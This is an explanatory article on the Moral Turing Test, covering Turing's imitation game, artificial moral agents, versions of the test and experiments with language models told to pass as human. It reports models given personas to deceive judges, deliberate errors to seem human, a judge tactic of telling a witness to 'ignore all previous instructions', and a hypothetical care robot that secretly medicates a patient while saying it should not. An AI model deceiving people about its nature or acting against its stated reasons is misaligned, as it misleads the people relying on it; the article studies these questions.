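# The Moral Turing Test: can a machine's moral decisions be made indistinguishable from a person's?

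## What are the Turing test and an artificial moral agent?

The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test (MTT) in 2000 as a test for machines that make moral decisions. A judge sees moral answers or actions from a human and from a machine and tries to pick out the machine. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. The test combines the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 with the idea of an artificial moral agent, a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it decides what to do. Philosophers have since argued over what a pass would prove, and researchers have more recently run versions of the test with language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

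### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" and within a paragraph replaced it with a game. To answer the original question, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If common usage fixed those definitions, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

The game starts with a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator, or judge (C). The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and at the end must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although the man can copy any assurance she gives. They exchange questions and answers in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that the judge can't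 identify the players by their voices.

Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced the original question with whether the machine would mislead judges as often as the man did. Most later versions drop the man and the woman and ask the judge to tell a machine from a person.

The judge may ask about nearly anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry), a small chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The judge may not see, touch or hear the witnesses, or demand a practical demonstration. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from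 physical ones, and saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh.

Turing also raised the objection that a machine might lose his game because it does something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine turns out to play well. A win is therefore some evidence about the machine, but a loss may show only that it is unlike us. The moral version has the same problem, since a machine with sound but unfamiliar moral judgment could fail it.

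Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. People have often read this figure as a pass mark. On that basis, the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that Turing was predicting how far computers would have come by a certain date, not setting a criterion for success. In 1952 Turing said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass, which fits their reading.

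Machines have now far exceeded the forecast. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at the same time. When they told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. In a repeat with fifteen-minute games and the newer GPT-5, judges identified the machine in 41% of games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish test in which judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and could not decide in the other three.

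Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They set no time limit, and their judges took about 14 minutes on average and correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. But the machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. More usefully, they also ran the man-and-woman game as Turing described it, and judges were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. GPT-5's 41% would just about meet that standard, although different people produced the two figures under different rules. Anyone running a moral version of the test must also decide how long judges get, what instructions the machine receives and what error rate counts as a pass.

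### Artificial moral agents

Turing listed "tell right from wrong" among the things people say a machine could never do, along with having a sense of humour and making mistakes. He said people usually offer no support for such claims, and he suspected they were generalising from the crude machines they had seen.

An artificial moral agent is a program or robot built to take moral considerations into account when it decides or acts. The term leaves open whether such a machine is conscious or could fairly be held responsible. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, deliberately put those questions off. They saw the engineering problem as getting machines "to act as if they were moral agents", which people can work on whatever they believe about machine minds. The three themselves disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind.

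They wanted such machines for a practical reason. An autonomous system that does harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but the person it harms is still hurt. To avoid harm, a system has to detect that harm is possible and choose accordingly. One of their examples happened to Allen, who drove from Texas to California and tried to buy petrol with a card he had not used on the way. The card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious. An automated medical system that turned down a life-saving operation would do far more harm than one that declined a card.

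Plenty of machines have moral effects without being moral agents in this sense. The philosopher James Moor classified them in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), and most writers on the subject still use his terms. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks that the customer has the funds, pays out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. It has no concept of theft or honesty and doesn't need one, because its designers did that thinking beforehand.

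An explicit ethical agent handles ethical information itself. It can identify what matters morally in a variety of situations, work out what should be done, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor described such an agent as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. His example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws in order of priority: they must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, they must obey human orders, and they must protect themselves. Moor noted that the first law, applied thoroughly, could oblige robots to roam the world looking for harm to prevent.

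The last kind are full ethical agents, and the standard example is a normal adult human. Like explicit agents, they make ethical judgments over a wide range of situations, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts and aims that are about something).

Moor recommended that builders aim for explicit agents, since full ones might never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. In 2009 he still called a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic. Language models can now take a dilemma that nobody prepared them for, name the considerations on each side and recommend a course of action, which is at least the outward behavior he had in mind. The MTT examines this same behavior. A judge can tell from a machine's answers whether it noticed the morally important facts, but not whether it is conscious or has free will. A pass is therefore much better evidence that a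 machine behaves like an explicit agent than that it is a full one.

### Three families of moral theory

A machine that is to work out what should be done needs a standard of right action, and philosophers have long disagreed about what that standard is. They usually sort the main positions into three families. Allen and colleagues provide a useful case for comparing them, adapted from a thought experiment that Philippa Foot published in 1967. In their version, a computer is driving a runaway train toward five workers, and the only other track has one worker on it.

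Consequentialism judges an action by its results. One death is less bad than five, so if nothing else is at stake the computer should switch tracks.

Deontology judges an action by whether it respects duties and rights, some of which hold even when breaking them would produce a better result. A deontologist with a strict rule against killing may say that the computer must not steer into the lone worker. Another may allow it because the worker's death would be a side effect of saving the five, not the means of saving them. This second deontologist can consistently forbid pushing a bystander off a bridge to stop the train, even though that would also kill one person to save five.

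Virtue ethics is based on character. The right choice is the one a compassionate, brave and sensible person would make at the controls, and the theory has no formula for working this out. Two good drivers might choose differently, and a virtue ethicist would also care about how each of them chose and how they felt about it afterwards.

Small changes to the case create further disagreements. Suppose, as Allen and colleagues do, that the person alone on the second track is a child, and that the computer has this information. Some consequentialists would count the years of life that the child stands to lose, which narrows the difference between the two tracks. Many deontologists would refuse to rank people by age. Somebody has to make a moral choice about whether the software should use or ignore the child's age.

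Designers tend to favour consequentialist theories because they are easier to build into a machine. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, one of the builders of an experimental robot explains that a machine can estimate consequences by simulating them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. Della Foresta (2020) goes further and argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics. However, being easy to program is weak evidence that a moral theory is true, and the difficulty of coding an alternative would not answer a deontologist's objection to switching the train to another track.

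### Building without agreement

Engineers can usually specify what counts as success. A good chess program wins at chess, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner leaves a clean floor with little supervision. Allen and colleagues point out that moral behaviour has no such specification. Should a household robot help a stranger if that delays its owner's chores? Should the owner be able to change that in the settings? If every option seems likely to hurt someone, should the machine hand the decision back to a human, and is it still autonomous if it does? Philosophers have worked on such questions for centuries. Designers need some way to tell when they have succeeded, whether they write moral principles into a machine or have it learn from examples.

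Turing faced a similar problem with the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a contest that people with different theories of thinking could all score in the same way. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed doing the same for morality. A consequentialist and a deontologist who disagree about whether the train should switch tracks can still agree on whether judges told the machine's answers from a person's. Most people manage to be competent moral agents without an agreed theory, and a machine that nobody could distinguish from them would seem to have an equal claim to competence.

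The disagreement returns elsewhere, because the people who serve as the standard disagree with one another. For this reason, Moor thought that asking a robot to justify its decisions would be a more credible check than comparing them with human ones. On a dilemma that splits the public evenly, a machine can give either answer and still sound like a person, so a judge can learn almost nothing from the choice alone about whether a person or a machine made it.

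## What would a machine have to do to pass a Moral Turing Test?

*Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) sets out three versions of the MTT. It spends only a couple of pages on the test and is mostly about whether a computer could follow an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. The first version uses a conversation and the second uses descriptions of actions. Allen, Varner and Zinser found a fault in each, and in their third version the judge no longer tries to spot the machine.

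An imaginary care robot in a nursing home shows how much the choice of version of the test matters. One evening the robot brings a man his blood-pressure tablet, and he refuses it because it makes him dizzy. Missing one dose will probably do him no harm, but missing a week of them could. The robot can accept his refusal, ask again later, tell the nurse, or crush the tablet into his yoghurt and say nothing. Human carers in the same home face the same choice most days.

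### A conversation restricted to morality

In the simplest version, judges exchange written messages with a person and a machine, as in Turing's test, but only about moral matters. If the judges can't identify the machine more often than chance, it is a moral agent by this criterion.

A judge might ask what a carer should do when a patient refuses a tablet, then vary the case by adding that the patient has dementia, or that his daughter has asked the carer to hide the tablet in his food. To pass, the machine has to give answers that would not stand out among those of the human comparison group, whether or not they are good answers. Turing's machine got sums wrong on purpose, and a machine in this test might likewise have to sound irritated with the patient or overlook something obvious about the daughter.

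Keeping the conversation to morality is difficult. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, gives the example of a judge who asks "Are you a machine?" The question has no moral content, but the answer is either truthful or a lie. A machine that answers honestly fails the test at once, and one that lies has done something most people would hold against a moral agent. Even if the organisers forbade the question, a judge could ask about the last time the respondent looked after a sick relative, and the machine would have to invent an answer or look evasive.

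Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves objected that this version rewards giving reasons over acting well. That may suit a Kantian, for whom the reasons behind an action matter most, but anyone who judges actions by their results will want to know what the action led to. This version is also unfair to agents who behave decently but can't explain themselves, such as a carer who is gentle with patients but bad at discussing ethics.

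The care robot's actions could contradict what it says without anyone intending it. Suppose a language model handles its conversation while a separate program dispenses the medicine. The model explains very well why nobody should medicate a competent adult in secret, but the dispensing program crushes the tablet into the yoghurt after the second refusal. The robot passes the test because the judges read only the explanation.

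*Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested a prize contest based on the test. One commenter replied that a psychopath might pass without difficulty. According to other replies, a moral machine could fail for stating a controversial view, or for spelling out the bad consequences of a belief that people prefer not to think through. So passing or failing a conversational test is weak evidence of how a machine will behave.

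### Descriptions of what each agent did

To include conduct in the test, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed giving judges pairs of descriptions, one of a morally significant action by a person and one of such an action by a machine. An editor first removes anything that would identify either. The judge again tries to pick out the machine, and the machine fails if judges identify it more often than they would by chance.

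The descriptions are of actual actions, so the machine must have done something. One description in a pair might read: "The patient refused the tablet. The carer asked why, noted the dizziness, came back half an hour later to ask again, and told the nurse." The other might be: "The patient refused the tablet. The carer told him not to be silly, left it by the bed, and forgot to mention it at the end of the shift."

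Whoever writes these accounts has a lot of influence over the result. The robot's log may show that it came back after 30 minutes and 0 seconds, which would identify it as a machine, so the writer rounds the figure. But some of the details that identify an agent also matter morally. If the human carer sat down and held the man's hand, and the robot has no hands, that detail helps the judge find the machine, but cutting it would leave out the kindest thing anyone did that evening.

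Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that this version is still about words. They distinguish attributing a moral quality to an action from performing the action, and argue that describing an action can't guarantee that an agent will perform it when a situation calls for it. A person can correctly write that it is good to help others and yet never help anybody. Similarly, a machine that calls Mr X's lie wrong has shown that it can attribute wrongness, but not how it would behave in Mr X's place.

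This criticism of the conversation version is sound, and close to the one that Allen, Varner and Zinser had already made. It is weaker against the version that uses descriptions. At one point Thomas and Hussain have the judge giving descriptions to the machine for moral assessment, but in the 2000 proposal the machine has already acted and the judge does the assessing. The judge must still rely on someone's account of what happened, but that is a narrower problem, and video or sensor logs would solve much of it. Thomas and Hussain's distinction applies more strongly to experimenters who ask a machine what it would do and then treat the answer as if the machine had acted.

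Another objection, from Allen, Varner and Zinser, is that judges might recognise the machine because it consistently acts better than a person would in the same situation, in which case distinguishability is "the wrong criterion". The care robot, for example, never snaps at the patient or forgets to tell the nurse. After reading a few pairs, a judge could learn that the better carer is the machine, and the robot would fail because of its good care. Its designers could then raise its score by making it forget to tell the nurse one time in ten. This may also have happened with written answers. Antipov reports that Aharoni and colleagues, who ran a version of the test in 2024, thought their participants might have recognised the computer because its moral responses seemed better than the human ones.

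### The comparative test

In the comparative MTT, the judge sees the same pairs of descriptions but says whether one agent acted less morally than the other, instead of identifying which is the machine. The machine passes if judges do not name it as the less moral agent significantly more often than they name the person.

The careful robot, which talked well but then failed for being too good, passes the comparative test easily. The robot with the yoghurt routine passed the conversation, but if human carers in the home rarely medicate anyone in secret, it will fail here because judges who read about its actions will keep naming it as the less moral agent. A third robot could pass all three versions by talking like the home's carers and copying what they do, including their bad habits. The comparative test requires only that a machine be no worse than the people beside it, so a badly run home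 would set a low standard.

The change also brings back a problem that the MTT was meant to get around, which is disagreement about ethical standards. In the MTT, a judge can guess which agent is the machine without having any view about what the carer ought to have done, but a judge in the comparative test needs such a view. Someone who cares most about the patient's independence may prefer the carer who accepted his refusal, while someone who cares most about his health may prefer the carer who kept asking. If judges split evenly, the machine passes whichever choice it made. The result is then partly a poll of the judges' moral opinions, and Turing designed his game to avoid settling questions by opinion poll.

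*Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test*, a later attempt to build a working version, treats imitation as the core of the 2000 proposal. That is true of the tests based on conversation and descriptions, but the comparative test allows the machine to act in ways no person would, as long as judges don't consider its conduct less moral than a person's. The researchers Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that even this version ultimately rests on imitation, because human conduct is still the standard.

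Allen, Varner and Zinser recognised that the test might still be too lenient. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs and name the robot as less moral in 40 and the human carers in 60, so the robot passes comfortably. But the human lapses may all be minor, such as a sharp word or a late tablet, while the robot's 40 include the night it accepted a refusal from a man too feverish and confused to know what he was refusing. The rule ignores how bad each lapse was. People may reasonably want a machine never to act worse than a person would.

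That stricter rule is hard to apply. Suppose the robot and the carer behave identically in ten pairs, and the judge has to name one of them each time. A judge who guesses would avoid naming the robot in only about one run in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰), so a robot exactly as good as a person would nearly always fail. The judge therefore has to be able to answer "neither", which the original wording allows. Organisers would probably also want several judges to agree before they counted a pair against the machine.

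"Never worse than a person" also doesn't specify which person. In a 2011 exchange with Allen, *The Future of Moral Machines*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy said he wanted machines that do what a wise or virtuous person would do, or at least mimic it. That is a much higher standard than matching an average carer at the end of a night shift. But Dancy also thought a machine need not do everything a wise person does. A wise carer who overrides a patient's wishes for good reason still regrets it, whereas a machine, Dancy said, need only select the appropriate option in each situation. On this view, it is sensible to compare a machine's actions with those of exemplary people, but a judge who asks the robot whether it feels sorry is testing for something it doesn't need.

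### How Wallach and Allen later judged the idea

In 2006, Allen and colleagues still listed the criteria for success in building an artificial moral agent among the open questions, so Allen did not treat the MTT as having settled them. Wendell Wallach and Allen discussed the test again in their book *Moral Machines* (2009) and devoted a 2012 paper, *Hard Problems*, to it.

According to Antipov, the 2012 paper identifies two problems in building such an agent. The first is choosing the norms the machine will use. The second is setting limits on its moral assessments, which means deciding how it recognises that a situation is morally significant and how it can tell when it has considered enough. To be useful and safe, a care robot has to recognise that a patient refusing a heart drug raises an ethical question and that a patient refusing a biscuit usually doesn't.

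Wallach and Allen conceded that no single MTT could cover every context in which a machine might operate. Designers build a machine for a task, such as passing on information about a patient's condition, and should test it on that task. They also thought that the usual tests of linguistic ability were not enough to assess moral ability.

Antipov regards this second concession as a criticism of the MTT itself, since he thinks the test is designed in a way that lets it assess only verbal ability. That is too strong, because the comparative version was about conduct from the start. The concession about contexts weakens the test's original aim more. In 2000, a pass was supposed to show that a machine was a moral agent by the chosen criterion, but by 2012 it would show only that a medication robot handles medication acceptably. Antipov accepts the test in this reduced role, as a useful check on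 devices made for particular circumstances, such as PARO, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal.

### The total Turing test applied to morality

A more ambitious response is to watch the machine act instead of reading about it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a test of this kind for intelligence in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), nine years before the MTT. He pointed out that people can do much more than exchange written messages. They recognise objects, pick them up, and deal with events as they happen. In his "total Turing test", a robot has to do everything that people can do in the real world, in a way that a person can't distinguish from human behaviour.

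Harnad wanted the whole range of abilities because a fragment is too easy to fake. He compared a program that works only in a small artificial setting to a law of motion that holds only for some objects in some situations. Anyone can invent many false laws that fit a few cases, but most fail when tested on a wider range. Similarly, a short list of rules could let the care robot do what carers do when residents refuse tablets, but be useless when two residents start fighting.

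Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the written test without robotic abilities, since its words would be connected only to other words. Language models that learned mostly from text have since passed for people in conversations of up to fifteen minutes, which counts against that prediction, although Harnad had in mind a conversation with no time limit. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he later ranked such tests from "toy" fragments of human ability at the bottom, through the written test and then the robotic one, to tests that also compare the machine's internal workings with ours. He thought the robotic level was the right target. A conversation confined to morality covers only part of what people can write about, so it is closer to a toy than to the full written test.

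Applied to morality, the total test would put the care robot on the ward for months among patients, relatives and staff. This would test moral sensitivity, which all three versions from 2000 leave out, because the judge raises the moral question in the conversation and an editor has already picked out the events that matter in the descriptions. If the man refuses his tablet one evening with slurred speech, and the robot records an ordinary refusal and moves on, its log contains nothing that looks morally significant, and the episode may never reach a judge. In the total test, the robot would have to notice the slurring by itself and fetch help in time.

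Arnold and Scheutz reply that a test this complete becomes real action with real consequences. The man with slurred speech may be having a stroke, and if the robot misses it, he is harmed even if the evening was meant as a test. According to Thomas and Hussain, Arnold and Scheutz think moral assessment should rest mainly on significant actions in actual situations, and they propose verification as an alternative to the test. If they are right, a nursing home can't use a total moral test to decide whether to let the robot in, because the robot must already be there to take it.

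This is a good reason not to use a total test as the first check on a machine, but hospitals do assess trainees on real patients, with a supervisor ready to step in. Roman Krzanowski and Kamil Trombik worked out a similar progression for machines, which Antipov calls the machine ethical safety test. The system first has to explain its decisions. It then faces difficult simulated situations, such as ones modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a researcher told people to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Next, it is tried in open, everyday conditions, and it works unsupervised only after those trials. Krzanowski and Trombik claim less for a pass than was claimed for the MTT. They say it would show that the machine avoids doing harm, but not whether it is moral.

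Another difficulty is that people watching a robot can see that it is one. Harnad thought that audiences raised on *Star Wars* would no longer hold a metal body against an otherwise convincing candidate. That seems optimistic for moral judgments, since Antipov describes an experiment in which people tended to disagree with a judgment when they suspected that a language model had produced it. *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* describes a way around the problem, in which people had to tell when a human was controlling an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The body was the same either way, so its appearance didn't show whether a human was in control. The experiment tested lifelike social behaviour, not moral decisions, but a nursing home could use the same method by having a nurse operate the care robot remotely on some shifts and letting its software run it on others.

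### Other tests with similar names

Moor's preference for asking a robot to justify itself became what Antipov calls the ethical competence test. The test uses situations with several possible responses, rather than paradoxes or yes-or-no dilemmas, and assessors rate the responses from less preferable to more ethical. They compare the machine's choices with those of people in similar conditions and require a rational and convincing explanation. The care robot would have to explain why it waited half an hour before asking again. Its rating would apply only to the kind of situation tested, because a machine may be competent in one kind and not another.

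Unlike the Moral Turing Test, the Turing Triage Test is meant to determine when a machine has moral standing, meaning that its own continued existence matters morally. The philosopher Robert Sparrow introduced it in *The Turing triage test* (2004). In his scenario, a hospital loses power and a doctor can keep only one of two patients alive. Later the hospital's artificial intelligence, which has been running on its own battery, starts to draw on the same supply. The doctor must now choose between the surviving patient and the machine, which would be destroyed if switched off. The machine passes if this choice is the same kind of dilemma as the first. Treating patients well is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing, and even a selfish machine could in principle pass, just as a selfish person has moral standing.

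None of these tests has become the accepted one. Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik surveyed ways to measure ethical reasoning in machines in 2026 and found that the field still lacks agreed standards for evaluating and comparing it. A claim that a machine has passed "the" Moral Turing Test could therefore refer to any of several tests.

| Version | What the judge sees | Question for the judge | What counts as a pass |
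|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation MTT | Written answers about morality from a person and a machine | Which is the machine? | Judges do no better than chance |
| Description MTT | Pairs of descriptions of real actions, without identifying details | Which agent is the machine? | Judges do no better than chance |
| Comparative MTT | The same pairs of descriptions | Is one agent less moral than the other? | Judges do not name the machine significantly more often than the person |
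| Stricter comparative MTT | The same pairs of descriptions | Is one agent less moral than the other? | Judges never rank the machine below the person |
| Total Turing test applied to morality | The machine's conduct among people, over a long period | Can you tell its conduct from a person's? | Judges cannot |
| Ethical competence test | Choices in situations with several options, with reasons | How ethical is the choice, and does the explanation convince you? | The choices compare well with people's and the reasons hold up |
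| Machine ethical safety test | Explanations, simulations, open trials, then unsupervised work | Does the machine avoid doing harm? | The machine gets through all four stages |
| Turing Triage Test | A choice between a patient's life and the machine's existence | Is this the same kind of dilemma as choosing between two patients? | It is |

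## How would an observer judge whether the decisions are indistinguishable?

If a nursing home ran one of these tests on its care robot, whether the judges could tell the robot from a person would depend partly on the robot, but also on who the judges were, which people it was compared with, how much of each answer the judges saw and how many answers they read. The organisers could make the same robot pass or fail by changing any of these.

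### Who judges

Most experimenters recruit ordinary people as observers. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used 286 American adults from a sample designed to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity.

A machine that fools lay judges may still be easy to detect. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, point out that a machine may escape detection because its answers carry no trace of their source or because the judge overlooks the traces. To separate these possibilities, they collected answers from people and from GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. A simple statistical model using only features of the writing, such as length, punctuation and typos, told the two sources apart with 92.5% accuracy. Human judges beat chance but made much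 less use of these features, and GPT-5 was a far better judge than they were.

Some people are very good at telling a machine's writing from a person's. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine people 60 non-fiction articles, half of them written by the language model GPT-4o. The four who never used such models for writing identified 57% of the machine's articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for a machine's, which is close to guessing, although they felt confident. The five who often wrote with language models identified 93% and mistook about 4%. Across 300 articles, including some that a model had reworded to avoid detection, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once. They knew which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the others distrusted any fancy vocabulary.

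Experience may help less in short chats, which give a judge less evidence. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between how often judges used chatbots and how accurate their judgments were.

Ethicists might notice flaws in moral reasoning that other people miss. For this reason, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked a panel of academics and clergy, as well as business students and lay people, to rate advice on moral dilemmas. But experts are hard to recruit, and only 11 of them made head-to-head choices between human and machine advice, too few for a precise result. They also judged which advice was more useful, and someone who judges advice well may be bad at telling whether a person or a machine wrote it.

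The choice of judges depends on what the organisers want to know. If the nursing home wants to know whether residents would notice a difference, it should ask people like its residents. If it wants to know whether the robot decides as carers do, it should use the best judges it can find, because fooling weak judges shows very little. In the robot-dog experiment, *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test*, people could only guess whether a human was in control, and the experimenters concluded that people had too little experience of robots to evaluate one. However, people who are good at spotting AI text rely mainly on how it is written, so they could identify a robot even if its decisions were perfectly human. Experienced carers would probably be better judges of the decisions themselves, because they know what their colleagues do when a resident refuses a tablet.

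### Whose decisions the machine has to match

Aharoni and colleagues collected their human answers from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. Raters then picked the best answer to each of ten questions, partly by how much they agreed with it, whereas the experiment used GPT-4's first answer to each. Aharoni and colleagues did this to make it a tough test of their prediction that judges would fail to tell the answers apart. But it means the experiment can't show how GPT-4 compares with a typical student, let alone a typical adult.

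Meincke and colleagues compared GPT-4 with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. Expertise in ethics may not make much difference to the answers, so an expert may not be a more demanding standard than a lay person. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the measures used to compare them. Experts also disagree with one another. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts and could not learn from two ethicists who gave different ones. Even if a machine's answers passed for Appiah's, another philosopher's readers might immediately tell them apart from that philosopher's.

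To use a saint as the standard, organisers would first have to agree on who counts as one. A machine that passes against ordinary carers would presumably stand out beside a saint, and vice versa, unless the two groups' answers were hard to tell apart.

The judges' culture matters as well as the comparison group's. Jones and Bergen ran their test with students at one Californian university and again with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Llama 3.1, a language model posing as a young person, won 45% of its games among the students and 65% among the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as campus slang and lunch spots. Shared moral expectations could have a similar effect. A judge who grew up where children are expected to decide for elderly parents might find nothing odd in a carer who obeys the daughter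 and hides the tablet, while a judge from elsewhere might think a machine had made a mistake.

The more varied the human answers are, the easier it is for a machine's answer to fall among them. A test against people from many cultures could therefore be easier to pass than a test against the night staff of one nursing home.

The people and the machine must also do the same task. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Models had written essays instead, and GPT-5.4's essays covered 68% of the philosophers' points. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same model to write a checklist, it covered 88%. Much of the apparent gap between the model and the philosophers came from the difference in instructions.

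### What the judge sees

A judge might see only the decisions, without any reasons for them. Suppose the question is whether a carer should hide a man's medication in his yoghurt, 90% of carers say no, and the machine always says no. When the judge compares the machine's answer with a carer's, the two are identical nine times out of ten, and the judge can only guess. In the tenth case the carer has said yes, and a judge who knows the machine always says no can identify it. Even this judge would be right only 55% of the time (10% plus half of the remaining 90%). A machine that only gives the most popular answer would therefore be almost undetectable, so passing this version of the test would mean very little.

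A judge can learn more from the reasons for a decision than from the decision alone. "It's his body and he knows what he's refusing" and "he might taste it and stop eating" lead to the same decision, but they show concern for different things. However, the style of the reasons also gives the judge clues that have little to do with morality. About 70% of the judges in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment said that the human and machine answers differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to that experiment, argues that style also explains why people rated the machine's answers so highly.

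Experimenters have tried several ways of hiding style. Aharoni and colleagues limited GPT-4 to 600 characters, corrected grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases such as "In my opinion". The machine's answers still averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the students'. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, had a language model shorten the machine's answers, add a few typos and imitate human examples. Judges' accuracy fell from 64% to below 60% but stayed above chance.

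Word choice still gave the machine away. Human answers used "I" more often, and the machine's answers used more words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing". These words are partly style and partly moral content. For example, "I couldn't live with myself" contains a first-person pronoun, but it also gives a reason that "it is not appropriate" doesn't give. An editor who removes every such clue will eventually remove the moral differences that the test is supposed to detect, leaving the judge with only a yes or no again.

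As a reasonable compromise, an editor can rewrite both answers at the same length and in the same plain style, keeping each decision and all the reasons for it. Rewriting only the machine's answers isn't enough, since the practised judges in Russell and colleagues' experiment detected paraphrased machine-written articles as easily as the originals. Organisers can also run the test with and without masking, as Garcia and colleagues did, and use the drop in accuracy to estimate how much of the judges' success came from style.

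Dialogue gives the judge the most information, because the judge can ask follow-up questions to check whether the answers are consistent. But judges who choose their own questions may not use it that way. In the chats that Jones and Bergen ran, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics are good for exposing a chatbot but don't test its morals. A moral dialogue therefore needs judges who prepare moral questions and follow up on the answers.

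### What the machine is told to do

A language model may answer as it normally would, or it may have instructions to pass as human. Aharoni and colleagues left GPT-4 on its default settings, apart from asking it to be direct and brief, because they wanted to know how people respond to the answers it ordinarily gives.

Jones and Bergen told all their language models to convince the judge that they were human. Some also received a detailed persona, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, so the instruction alone was not enough. A chatbot's manner can also matter. In *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (2024), 52% of judges took an unpleasant chatbot for a human and 64% a pleasant one.

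Jones and Bergen ask whether the model or whoever wrote its instructions deserves credit for a pass, and call this "a distinction without a difference", since developers could train the same behaviour into the model. Their argument is fair if the question is whether a machine *can* imitate a person, but less convincing for the nursing home, which would not employ a robot that pretends to be a laconic teenager. An instruction to seem human might also change the decision itself. For example, the robot might be more willing to say that it would hide the tablet, because a tired carer might hide it.

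Organisers can avoid this problem by having the machine decide under its normal instructions and disguising only the wording afterwards, as Garcia and colleagues did. If it passes only when they tell it to act human before it decides, they have evidence that it can imitate people, but not that it makes humanlike decisions under its normal instructions.

### Paired choice and single presentation

In a paired choice, the judge sees one human answer and one machine answer and must say which is which, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. In single presentation, the judge sees one answer at a time and labels it "human" or "machine". This is closer to everyday life, where a person reading advice rarely has a second answer to compare, but the results are harder to interpret because some judges are quicker than others to suspect a machine.

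Suspicion also leads judges to mistake real people for machines. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, about what chance would produce, and took real people for humans in only 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) explains that as people come to expect more of machines, they mistake more humans for them. GPT-4 therefore passes if the standard is chance, but fails the stricter standard in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), which requires judges to call a machine human as often as they do real people. The experiment with pleasant and unpleasant chatbots used a much lower standard, counting a machine as successful if it fooled 30% of judges, a figure that comes from Turing's forecast.

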